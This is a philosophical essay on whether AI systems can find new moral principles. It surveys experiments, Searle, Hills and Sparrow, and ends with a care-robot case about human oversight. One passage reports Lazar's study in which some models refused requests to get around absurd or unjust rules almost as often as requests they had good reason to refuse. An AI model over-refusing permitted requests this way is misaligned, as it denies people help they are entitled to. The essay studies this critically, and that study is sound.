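Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability that the model gives to this label after reading the other claims with their labels. The sum is high when the labels make one another predictable. The search works as follows:

1. Give a few claims random labels.
2. Choose a claim and label it, or reconsider the label it already has.
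3. Repair any contradictions, such as counting both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. Occasionally keep a change that lowers it, so that the search does not get stuck.
5. Go back to step 2.

The researchers applied this to four open models trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. On 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank, the labels matched the human ones at least 81 per cent of the time for every model. On ETHICS, another collection of human moral judgments, a small Mistral model's accuracy rose from 67 to 96 per cent for everyday morality, but only from 49 to 60 per cent for judging which situation is more pleasant.

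The method resembles reflective equilibrium in rewarding judgments that fit one another. But the model learned which judgments belong together from human writing, and the tests measure agreement with human labels. If the search had found a moral truth that the labellers had missed, the tests would have counted it as an error. The results therefore show that a model can recover common moral judgments without labels, but not that it can go beyond them. The search can also find coherence in something other than morality. Alizadeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which irrelevant features of the text satisfied a consistency test just as well as the concept the researchers were looking for.

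Models may be less coherent when left to answer one question at a time. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) wrote four scenarios, including one in which someone tells a dying mother with dementia that her late husband is at the grocery store. For each scenario, they wrote three questions each in the spirit of deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism and virtue ethics (which looks at the agent's character). They put these 36 questions to three fairly small models. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into logical statements, and the researchers looked for contradictions between answers about the same scenario and theory.

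They report a contradiction rate of 78 per cent for the worst combination, the duty-based questions about the mother, where seven of nine pairs of answers conflicted. Over all scenarios and theories, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 per cent.

Even this may be too high. One question about the mother described the lie as violating a universal duty to tell the truth, while another described telling the truth as neglecting a duty to protect a vulnerable person, so a sensible person might well stress different things in reply. In the example Nokhiz and colleagues work through, one answer makes the verdict depend on motives and consequences, and the other on weighing honesty against harm. These answers look more like two ways of hedging than a contradiction.

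The two studies are compatible, although both used versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The coherence search considers many claims at once and repairs the clashes, whereas a model that answers a single question does not check its answer against those it would give to other questions. If a model's verdict on the lie depends on the wording of the question, the definitions of novelty are hard to apply, because the model has no single set K of accepted rules and judgments. The same principle could be newly stated relative to one of its answers and revising relative to another. A designer could avoid this by running the coherence search first and using the resulting labels as K.

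### Looking for the parts of a dilemma

The claim that language models only recombine what they have read is about how the models work, so looking inside a model might seem the best way to check it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, examined whether small open models represent a moral dilemma as a combination of simpler moral ideas. The simpler ideas came from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

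The method uses probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. Reblitz-Richardson ran 32 sentences about care and 32 matched neutral sentences through a model. Each sentence produced a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, and the probe learned a direction that separates the two groups. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes the same way for the other five foundations and for dilemmas between each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In a dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony.

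The directions for care and authority span a plane. Let a and b be perpendicular vectors of length 1 in that plane, and let d be the dilemma's direction, also of length 1. The share of d that lies in the plane is

S = (d · a)² + (d · b)²

S ranges from 0, when the dilemma's direction has nothing in common with the two foundations, to 1, when it is a mixture of them. At the layers where it was highest, S averaged 0.118 over the 15 types of dilemma, compared with 0.044 for pairs of foundations not involved in the dilemma. It would be about 0.001 for a random direction. The dilemma's direction therefore overlaps more with the foundations involved than with other pairs, but about 88 per cent of it lies outside their plane.

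The remainder of 88 per cent is not evidence that the model has added a new idea. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remainder represents the conflict itself, but also that it probably reflects differences in style, because the dilemmas are short narratives and the sentences about foundations are plain statements. Another of the paper's results supports the explanation based on style. In a larger model, Reblitz-Richardson estimated each foundation's direction again from a different set of texts, with only five texts per foundation. The cosine between the old and new directions for the same foundation was between 0.07 and 0.21, which means that one direction accounts for at most about 4 per cent of the other (the square of the cosine). Two estimates of the same foundation can therefore leave a remainder even larger than 88 per cent.

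A probe can show that a simple classifier can read some information from a model's internal numbers, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. To find that out, researchers would have to change the numbers along the probe's direction and see whether the answers change. A probe also needs labelled examples, so nobody could have trained one to detect sexual harassment before people had identified cases of it.

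Even if a dilemma only recombined existing concepts, that would not settle whether a model can generate new moral principles. "Relieve a dying patient's agony even if it means breaking protocol" combines only care and authority, but it could give guidance to a hospital that had never ranked the two. Being limited to recombination rules out only principles that need a concept the model cannot build from those it has.

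### From preferences to principles

A principle is hard to examine if it stays hidden in a model's parameters. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which developers write principles and train a model to follow them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Arduin Findeis and colleagues did the reverse, deriving principles from records of which of two replies people preferred. A language model suggests principles that would explain each choice, and the method groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. It then tests how well each principle predicts people's choices and keeps the best predictors. Another model can use the resulting short list to reconstruct most of the choices.

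MedEthEx did something similar when it found short rules that fitted ethicists' verdicts, but here the language model proposes the features as well as the rules. In GenEth, an ethicist had to name the missing feature whenever two cases clashed, and a language model could now suggest candidates. This seems to be the clearest thing language models add to the older methods.

The principles themselves are less impressive. Many are about style, such as being clear or well organised, because style affects which reply people prefer. Rajiv Movva and colleagues used a related method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), which breaks replies down into features without a list made beforehand. They found that users of LMArena, a website where people vote on models' replies, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. This was useful to developers who train models on those votes,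 but "a toxic reply is better than a refusal" describes how people voted, and hardly anyone would accept it as a moral principle.

Neither group presents its principles as new to ethics. The principles summarize choices people have already made, so they are at most newly stated. They can fill gaps when a model applies them to new pairs of replies, but different lists can fit the same choices about equally well, just as both of Sunstein's principles fitted the six dismissals.

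### A model that has read nothing recent

*The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (Zgliczyński-Cuber, 2025) suggests that specially designed AI systems might find "moral meta-patterns" that people miss because of their biology and culture. The proposal is theoretical, and it defines these patterns partly by their presence in different ethical systems across cultures and periods. A pattern that meets this condition is already implicit in what people have thought, so only its statement could be new. But the paper also proposes that a genuine pattern should help to predict how ethical systems will develop, which suggests a better test.

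Researchers could train a model only on texts from before a certain date and then ask it about a problem for which people later accepted a new principle. If the model produced that principle, it could not have copied it from the people who introduced it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar test for physics, in which a model trained on nothing later than 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

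For ethics, one could use Lemkin's idea of genocide. The researchers would train a model on texts up to 1913, describe a government that sets out to destroy a people, and ask what wrongs it is committing. A model that listed a great many murders would be applying an old principle. One that added that destroying a people is a further wrong would have anticipated Lemkin by about thirty years. To be convincing, the test would have to meet several conditions:

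- The model has to start from scratch. Old books often come with modern introductions and notes, and some have the wrong date in the catalogue, so somebody has to clean the texts.
- People with modern views must not train the model to give answers they like.
- The question must not contain the answer. "Is destroying a people a separate crime?" gives away most of what Lemkin contributed.
- The researchers have to decide in advance what counts as a success, and report every principle the model suggests. A model that suggests a thousand principles will get some right by luck.
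- Someone has to check the earlier texts for the same idea. A model with a cut-off of 1700 would prove little by condemning slavery, since Gregory of Nyssa had done so in 379.

Some projects have made partial progress towards a test for new principles. *ProgressGym* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, uses historical texts from nine centuries and includes the task of predicting how moral values will change. But its historical models are modern models with further training on old texts, so a correct prediction could come from the modern training data. In 2025, Daniel Göttlich, Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues began to build models from scratch, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. They also tried to train these models for conversation without changing the moral views learned from the period's texts. They aim to help researchers study what people thought at the time, but the test for new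 principles would also need models like these.

A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1913 than today's models learn from, and a model might fail simply because it is small. A success would also need careful interpretation. Astronomers could check general relativity against an eclipse in 1919, but the test in ethics relies on what people later came to accept. In the early twentieth century, many governments adopted laws for the compulsory sterilisation of people they considered unfit. A model with a cut-off of 1900 that recommended such laws would have been wrong, even though it anticipated a principle that many people soon accepted.

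## Following the rules of moral argument and understanding it

A model trained only on text from 1913 or earlier might write that destroying a people is a wrong beyond the murder of its members, without understanding why murder is bad. Moral argument has accepted moves, as a game does. Someone who claims a right can expect the reply that other people have rights too, and someone accused of inconsistency has to point to a relevant difference between the cases. A good school debater can make these moves for whichever side she draws, even one she finds repugnant. But people argue about right and wrong to find out how to treat one another, and a player could make every accepted move without grasping that purpose.

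### A moral adviser in the Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that a program could talk sensibly about anything without understanding it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined being locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the shapes in the book and passes back the characters it prescribes. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He handles the symbols by their shape, as a computer does, and understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

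Suppose the letters ask for moral advice. A woman in Chengdu writes that her mother has dementia and keeps asking for her dead husband. The man in the room copies out a wise and gentle reply without knowing that the letter is about a mother or raises a moral question. He may understand ethics well, and some of the advice he has sent might horrify him if somebody translated it, but his moral understanding plays no part in the replies.

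According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, book and boxes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Searle's critics can reply that there would be two systems in one head, and that questioning the English speaker wouldn't show what the other one understands. Neither side has persuaded the other.

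The dispute matters less for moral principles than one might expect. If Searle is right, his argument applies equally to programs that discuss the weather and programs that discuss right and wrong, so it is not specific to morality. Searle also assumes that the replies are as good as a native speaker's. If a reply contained a principle that nobody had stated before, the woman in Chengdu could think it over and adopt it, whether or not anything in the room understood it.

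### Six abilities

The British philosopher Alison Hills offers a more specific account of what moral understanding is. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she distinguishes it from moral knowledge. Someone whose trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong may come to know that it is wrong without understanding why. To understand why, she needs a set of abilities, which Hills thinks people can have to a greater or lesser degree. Applied to the salesman who exploited a widow's grief to sell her something, they are the abilities to:

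1. follow someone else's explanation of why he did wrong;
2. explain it in one's own words;
3. conclude that he did wrong from the fact that he exploited her grief;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, such as that of an undertaker who talks a family into a coffin they can't afford;
5. give the right reason when told only that the salesman did wrong;
6. give the right reason when told only that the undertaker did wrong.

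A system could display all six abilities in writing, although the first would show only indirectly, in its answers to questions about the explanation. But a tester sees individual answers and has to infer an ability from them. A system that had memorised a discussion of the salesman could pass every test except the one about the undertaker. The fourth and sixth abilities are therefore the most informative to test, provided the similar case is new to the system.

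A correct explanation may also have nothing to do with the verdict it accompanies. A model might condemn the salesman because texts that mention widows and salesmen usually end badly for the salesman, and then separately generate a paragraph about exploitation. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. In 33 of them, researchers asked for justifications, but none investigated whether the verdicts rested on those justifications. One way to test this is to remove the feature that the explanation cites. If the case is changed so that the widow recovered long ago and phoned the salesman herself, a model that condemned him for exploiting her grief should change its verdict.

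In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis that Hills helped to supervise, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems lack moral understanding and do not respond to moral reasons. Unlike Searle, Semler thinks that future AI systems could in principle be moral agents without being conscious.

Hills's list also leaves out behaviour. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* distinguishes analytical competence (recognising and understanding reasons) from practical competence (being disposed to act on them). A con artist may understand exactly why fraud is wrong and still commit it. All six of Hills's abilities are analytical, and arriving at a principle depends on analytical rather than practical competence.

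### Move 37 and the missing scorer

A machine has already found something new in a game with fixed rules. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was so odd that professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. Its developers later reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. Lee lost that game and the match, and players now study the move. AlphaGo had learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself, with winning as its only goal. It is hard to see how understanding the purpose of Go could have helped.

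A strong player can win despite a blunder, so winning a game does not prove that every move in it was good. Anyone can test a move by playing on from the same position many times, with and without the move, and counting the wins. The rules determine who won, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the move.

Suppose a program proposes that doctors should lie to patients about their chances of survival whenever false hope would prolong their lives. This could be an insight or an error. Researchers might find in a trial that deceived patients lived two months longer, but that would not settle the disagreement with someone who rejects the principle, which is about whether two months of life are worth more than knowing the truth.

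Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, explains the difference through the word "good". When people play chess to win, a good move is defined as one that makes winning more likely. We have no such definition for good conduct in general. Even in chess, he points out, the same move could be a blunder, a kindness to a child or an attempt to hustle an opponent. So the result of the game shows whether a move was good for winning, but not whether it was a good way to treat the child.

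Designers can supply a scorer themselves by using the verdicts of experts. But experts disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* notes that MedEthEx needs one definite answer for every training case, so it cannot learn from two trainers who disagree, and that medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole frameworks. Taking a vote does not always help, as Snoswell and colleagues point out with reference to a result by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. Three ethicists might vote like this on a patient who refuses treatment:

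| | Is his refusal autonomous? | Must doctors accept every autonomous refusal? | Must his doctor accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ethicist | yes | yes | yes |
| Second ethicist | yes | no | no |
| Third ethicist | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each ethicist is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. A program that learned from them would have no consistent principle to find.

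Snoswell and colleagues would therefore stop looking for a correct answer in most hard cases and ask whether a system is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should give adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. This standard suits an adviser on everyday problems much better than a moral pioneer, particularly if "acceptable" means socially acceptable, as it does in Lazar's version. Gregory of Nyssa's verdict on slavery, for example, was well outside the range his society accepted.

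### Producing a principle and recognising a good one

A program that printed every string of ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000 would eventually print "lie when only a lie will prevent a serious harm". It would also print "never lie even when only a lie will prevent harm", along with a great deal of gibberish. There are 10³⁰ such strings, so printing them all at a billion a second would take about 30 trillion years. A program can easily produce principles, but to produce good ones in a reasonable time it needs some way to recognise them, or at least to recognise which directions look promising.

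In many fields, recognizing good work is easier than producing it, as with mathematical proofs, and Snoswell and colleagues hope to use this difference in ethics. They propose collecting examples of good moral reasoning under several sensible theories, training a verifier to identify such reasoning, and using the verifier to train other models. A verifier could probably check much of what makes an argument good, such as whether the conclusion follows and whether the argument overlooks an obvious harm. But it would learn from arguments that people already consider good, so it might well reject a principle as unfamiliar as Gregory's.

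Someone could write an explicit rule for recognising good principles, such as "prefer the principle that fits the most considered judgments". That rule might itself be good or bad, as might any rule for assessing it, so at some point somebody has to judge without a further rule.

People stop this regress by judging, but that does not mean they have a guarantee that machines lack. The rule-following problem applies to a person's grasp of a principle as well as to a program's. And if the human brain works by some procedure, however complicated, then a rule-based system in the wide sense can already recognise good principles. People do have more sources of evidence. Carmita Wood could draw on her own experience. Whole societies try out principles, hear complaints from those who suffer under them, and sometimes change their minds a century later. Even then, they can only compare a later judgment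 with an earlier one.

### Moral Turing tests

In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted Turing's imitation game to ethics. In their moral Turing test, a judge discusses only moral questions with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge does no better than chance at telling them apart. They saw that judges might recognize a machine because it was more moral than people, so they also suggested a comparative version. In that version, judges decide which of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if they do not pick it more often than the person.

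Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) tried both ideas in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without identifying the source. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every dimension, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test. When the participants learned that a computer had written some of the evaluations and had to say which, they did better than chance, so GPT-4 failed the original test. The researchers suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's evaluations by their quality.

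Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) used a tougher comparison, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. Scientific American reported the result in *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, but noted that such models lack emotion and self-consciousness.

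These studies measure readers' impressions of advice. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* suggests that sophisticated language may shape these impressions, and language models excel at fluent, orderly prose. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected in 2016 that a test of imitation rewards machines for seeming moral, and argued that verifying how a system reaches its decisions would be better. A moral Turing test, like other tests that reward agreement, would also penalize a good principle that most raters rejected.

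### From performance to competence

In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors used the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility of imitation without understanding. One co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, explained the distinction behind the problem to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May doubts that current systems have moral competence, but says future ones might.

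Because models' training data includes most published dilemmas and the commentary on them, the researchers recommend new cases designed to mislead a system that relies on resemblance. One involves artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother, which can happen if an infertile man raises a child conceived with his own father's sperm. The family tree looks like the result of incest, but nobody has slept with a relative, so a model that condemned the arrangement as incest would be relying on the resemblance.

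They also recommend changing one detail at a time. The verdict on a lie to one's wife should depend on whether it protects a surprise party, but not on whether it is told on a Monday. Models have failed checks that change an irrelevant detail. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that very small changes to how a prompt labels the options can change the conclusions one would draw about a model's moral preferences.

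All these checks use cases that somebody has already written up. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 papers used a fixed set of cases, and that in almost all the cases the morally relevant features were pointed out to the model. They think only one paper gave models a raw stream of information to search. They estimate that 99 per cent of the work is already done once a case has been written up in the usual way.

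Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how much difference this makes. In their first experiment, six language models and a group of lay people each analysed 12 published cases. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a verdict and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. The researchers turned the comparisons into a score β for each source, with lay people at 0, using the formula

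P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which means its answer would beat a lay person's about 58 per cent of the time. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. A new group of 586 people judged the answers. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score of −0.35, which means its answer would beat a lay person's about 41 per cent of the time. The comparison favoured the people, because the researchers had picked the best human answer to each case. Professional philosophers did no better than the lay people on any task, so either lay people are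 as good at these tasks as philosophers or the judges could not tell the difference.

Those models are old, and a later experiment gave a more favourable result. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, generated 1,000 cases and had eight newer models list the morally relevant features of each. They then added noise (an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else) and used a program to measure how similar in meaning the lists were before and after. The number of features often changed, but the similarity stayed above the researchers' threshold for every model and every kind of noise.

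This method avoids having one model grade another, but it compares each model only with itself, so a model that overlooked the same feature in both versions of a case would pass. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that the lists are good in the first place. Lazar, who worked on both experiments, acknowledges that the newer test may be too easy, although a very small model did badly on the noisy cases. The emotional stories came from Shaw and colleagues' *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which reached a more pessimistic conclusion about models' moral judgments. Both findings could be correct, since a sad story might sway a model's verdict without changing which features it lists. Shaw and colleagues caution that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context.

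Two further experiments that Lazar describes test more directly whether models are like the debater who can argue for anything. In one, he and his colleagues made 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each slightly better to choose than the one below, as saving ten lives is better than saving nine. They had models choose between each rung and 30 unrelated statements. A model with settled priorities should choose higher rungs more often. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence, and a model without training as an assistant scored 10 per cent. So training produces something like a point of view, though it has gaps.

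In the other, models received requests for help getting around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, along with some requests they had good reason to refuse. The GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. Lazar blames the models' training, not a lack of ability. If he is right, a model may be able to explain why a rule is absurd but still defend it, showing analytical competence but not practical competence.

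### Can someone else have my dilemma?

Better test results would not persuade the philosopher Robert Sparrow that machines can be moral. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Adam installs an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists extremely accurately, follows its suggestion, and sleeps well afterwards.

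Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to fix his car. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow, but Adam is. Sparrow's explanation, which draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, goes roughly as follows:

1. It makes no difference to a calculation or a repair who does the reasoning.
2. A moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, who has to take it seriously and live with any remorse.
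3. The force of moral advice depends partly on the life of whoever gives it, so the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice.
4. A machine has had no such life, so it can offer only a shallow imitation of ethics.

The story supports the second step better than the fourth. Adam would be just as shallow if he phoned the panel of ethicists and obeyed them without thinking, so the fault lies in how he uses the advice. Sparrow also concedes that theoretical advice, such as an explanation of expected utility, can come from anyone, and that its value does not depend on its source. A new moral principle is much more like this advice than like the sympathy of someone who has sat at the same bedside. Sparrow objects that theoretical advice often fails to move people, which is a fair point about its effect but has no bearing on whether it is true.

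In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) changes the story. An AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is desperate and no living person knows him better than Hal does, so he lets Hal advise him but accepts that the decision is still his. Gogoshin expects readers to find nothing wrong with this. That is plausible, but Hal only tells Adam what fits the values he already has. If those values are bad or incomplete, Hal will not improve them, and Gogoshin agrees that a good adviser should also raise considerations the person has missed.

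A smaller example in the same paper answers Sparrow's third step more directly. Someone reads a moral message on a tea towel and decides to take it seriously, knowing nothing about who put it there or why. The tea towel has had no life either, though only the reader recognises that the message is worth taking seriously.

Gogoshin also argues that people fail morally more often through weakness, selfishness and inattention than through ignorance, and that a machine might follow its own advice more reliably. The evidence on language models so far suggests otherwise, since Snoswell and colleagues conclude that the models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. Gogoshin has a stronger answer to the objection that a machine's values are not its own. People also get their values at least partly from outside, and philosophers have not agreed on what makes values a person's own.

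For Sparks, by contrast, making a moral judgment requires stepping back from what one is inclined to do and asking whether it would be right. Someone who took "right" to mean "produces the most happiness" could not wonder whether producing the most happiness is right, and so would not be making moral judgments. By this standard, a machine that pursues a fixed reward fails, even if the reward is excellent. So does a machine trained to predict people's verdicts, which he thinks would also tend to preserve the morality of one time and place unchanged. He sees no reason why a machine could not step back and ask whether an action is right, but he says that nobody knows what brings such reflection to an end, which is the same regress that arises in recognising principles.

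The philosopher Oluwaseun Sanwoolu thinks machines don't need moral agency. According to the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (2025), she argues that the transformer, the design behind current language models, is a functional equivalent of what Kantians call practical judgment. It is sensitive to context, so it can form maxims that take morally important facts into account. If so, it could form the maxims that people had to supply for all the Kantian programs. She compares such a system to a child who learns honesty by copying adults before being able to explain why it is good.

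However, sensitivity to context is only part of practical judgment, which consists largely in knowing what to ignore. A model whose preferences shift when somebody relabels the options is sensitive to too much. The comparison with children is also less reassuring than it sounds, because when adults let children copy them, they expect understanding to follow.

### Who has to understand a new principle?

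The definitions of novelty don't refer to an author's state of mind, so the program that prints every ten-word string could produce a new principle without understanding any of the words.

Justification is more complicated, because both principles and people can have it. The reasons for the principle "People who create a danger should get the first chance to end it" are the same whether a nurse or a language model came up with it. But a person who adopts it needs grounds for doing so. She can assess the reasons herself, in which case she needs to understand them but the source doesn't. Or she can trust the source, as people trust a weather forecaster with a good record. A machine can build up such a record on familiar questions, where people mostly know what they think. But the record gives the least support for trusting a surprising principle, since none of its past successes involved one.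 Haas and her co-authors expect competence to be the best evidence of reliable performance on a large scale. On that view, a machine's understanding would give people a reason to take its surprising proposals seriously, though it would not make any of them correct.

Credit depends on understanding. Hills holds that someone who sees why an act is right deserves more praise for doing it than someone who does it only because a friend told her to, and the same seems true of stating a principle. If a nurse found specification B in a long list that a program had printed at random, saw what it would do for Ruth and defended it before the ethics committee, the credit would be hers. The case would be less clear if the program had picked out B itself, explained the reasons for it and applied it sensibly to patients who were new to it. Anyone who still gave the nurse all the credit would need an argument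 like Searle's or Sparks's, because the program would have shown every ability on Hills's list.

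## What follows for the design of moral machines

Somebody has to choose the morality a machine starts with, even if the machine can later go beyond it. Engineers usually try to encode values that most people share, partly because people trust machines that agree with them. Kenward and Sinclair (2021) argue in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* that this could hold back moral progress, but that encoding more progressive values would create its own problems.

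### Consensus or progress?

Their case against encoding consensus goes roughly like this:

1. People prefer machines whose moral judgments match their own, so companies will build machines that reflect prevailing norms.
2. People come to rely on systems that usually seem right, and gradually stop questioning them.
3. Moral progress has mostly come from minorities who won over the majority through argument, example and self-sacrifice.
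4. Someone who leaves a decision to a machine is harder for such a minority to reach.

The evidence comes from neighbouring fields. Non-religious Jews sometimes ask a rabbi to settle a medical dilemma, and over-reliance on autopilots has caused accidents. English employment law still contains rules from the days of masters and servants, because later laws built on them. Kenward and Sinclair also point out that people profess more progressive values than they act on. Most Europeans, for example, say they care a great deal about the environment. An "ethical" shopping assistant trained on what people actually buy could reassure them that they were already doing enough.

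The alternative, encoding more progressive values, has two problems. First, its legitimacy is questionable, because prevailing norms have some democratic standing, whereas an engineer's choice among progressive moralities reflects the engineer's own outlook. Second, it could provoke a backlash. People tend to belittle those who seem morally superior, especially when they would rather not follow the advice, and they discount the opinions of outsiders. They could react in both ways to moralizing from a machine, and advice from a distrusted source sometimes strengthens the opposite opinion.

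Kenward and Sinclair acknowledge that none of this research was about moral machines. Later studies give some reason to doubt the backlash, since Americans rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above other people's. But those participants didn't have to give anything up to agree with GPT-4, and the backlash should be strongest when following the advice would require a sacrifice.

Kenward and Sinclair's own evidence supports a better reply. If people profess better values than they act on, designers could encode those professed values. The machine would then improve on current behaviour without imposing an engineer's private morality. People might still resent its advice, but they could hardly call it illegitimate. This only works for ideals people already hold, so it would have done little for slaves in 379.

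Designers could also try to correct the consensus. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* proposes a method for improving moral judgments by avoiding ignorance, confusion and bias, with the allocation of donor kidneys as its test case. Correcting ignorance seems fairly safe. Deciding what counts as bias is harder, because a preference for younger patients could be a prejudice or a defensible principle. Systems that keep up with changing values, as *ProgressGym* proposes, would not stay fixed to the morality of one period. But they could also follow a change for the worse, such as the shift towards compulsory sterilisation.

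### A refusal the rules do not cover

Designers also have to decide what a machine should do when its moral principles don't settle a case. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects the views of eight contributors, including Susan and Michael Anderson, who built MedEthEx. The Andersons recommend keeping people involved in decisions where there is no agreement about the ethics. A strict version of this policy would let a machine act alone only where ethicists agree.

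Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, treats ethics as always unfinished, since people's answers to the question of how to live change as they do. She worries that machines that answer it for us would give us endless "moral holidays" (William James's phrase) until we lost the ability to question our own practices. She therefore argues that systems that support human decisions should regularly surprise their users. She means surprise that makes people reconsider how they see themselves or the world, unlike Turing's surprise at his own miscalculations.

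Suppose Ines, who is 84 and has fallen twice, lives at home with a care robot. Its rules cover what to do when she refuses meals or medicine. One evening she tells it to leave the bathroom while she bathes. The robot has no rule for a refusal to be watched, and its vocabulary has no term for privacy.

Under the strict policy, the robot has to call a supervisor, but it is already in the bathroom. If it stays still while it waits, it goes on watching her, which she refused, but if it leaves, she may fall with nobody there. The designer therefore has to choose what the robot does by default while it waits, and in doing so partly answers the question that the ethicists have not yet settled.

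Afterwards, an ethicist could enter the case into GenEth with privacy as a new feature. If other ethicists agreed with the verdict, the robot could handle the next refusal alone. If they disagreed, Ines would have to wait for a supervisor every time she wanted a bath. The ethicists might also agree on the wrong answer, especially if they were used to a care system that puts safety above nearly everything else.

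Delacroix would be more interested in what the refusal could teach the people who run the system. She suggests asking professionals for regular feedback and showing them short video clips that reverse their perspective. Ines's carers might watch a clip that shows the robot's camera as seen from the bath. They might then change the rule about bathrooms and ask why the robot also watches her in bed. But tired carers may click through the clips without watching, and whoever picks emotionally charged clips has a lot of influence over what the carers come to believe. Delacroix's proposal also doesn't give Ines the answer she needs tonight.

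The two policies can be combined fairly easily, even though they start from different positions. Agreement among ethicists can determine what the robot may do tonight, as long as nobody treats it as final, and the carers' feedback can change the rules next month. In his own contribution, Poulsen describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control before a collision. The robot could handle the wait in a similar way, by leaving the bathroom and listening at the door for a fall. Ines would get most of what she asked for, although a designer would have to think of this option beforehand.

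Delacroix is much more doubtful about machines that act on a morality of their own. Human moral habits are rooted in bodily feeling, so they are hard to break, and surprises help people to break them. A machine would revise its views without that struggle, and she expects its morality to drift so far from ours that we could no longer understand it. This seems too pessimistic about systems that learn from human writing and that developers keep retraining. Regina Rini, whom Delacroix quotes, would accept moral decisions that no human finds acceptable, provided the machine could give intelligible reasons for them. I would accept that condition for a machine that only makes suggestions, because people can examine its reasons before acting.

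### Proposing a principle and acting on it

The philosopher David Enoch has suggested using AI as a generator of moral hypotheses. A hypothesis only has to be worth testing, which is a much lower standard than a machine has to meet before it acts. Suppose that Ines's robot arrives at this principle:

*Leave when a competent person asks not to be watched, unless she is in immediate danger.*

If the robot only proposes the principle and the principle is wrong, somebody loses only the time it takes to read and reject it. If 10,000 robots adopt it overnight and each receives one relevant request a week, they will have applied it about 10,000 times before the carers hold their next weekly meeting, and some of the harm might be irreversible. A machine whose proposals are wrong nine times out of ten can still be useful if people recognise the tenth as a good one, but a robot with that record should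 not act on its own principles while helping someone in the bathroom.

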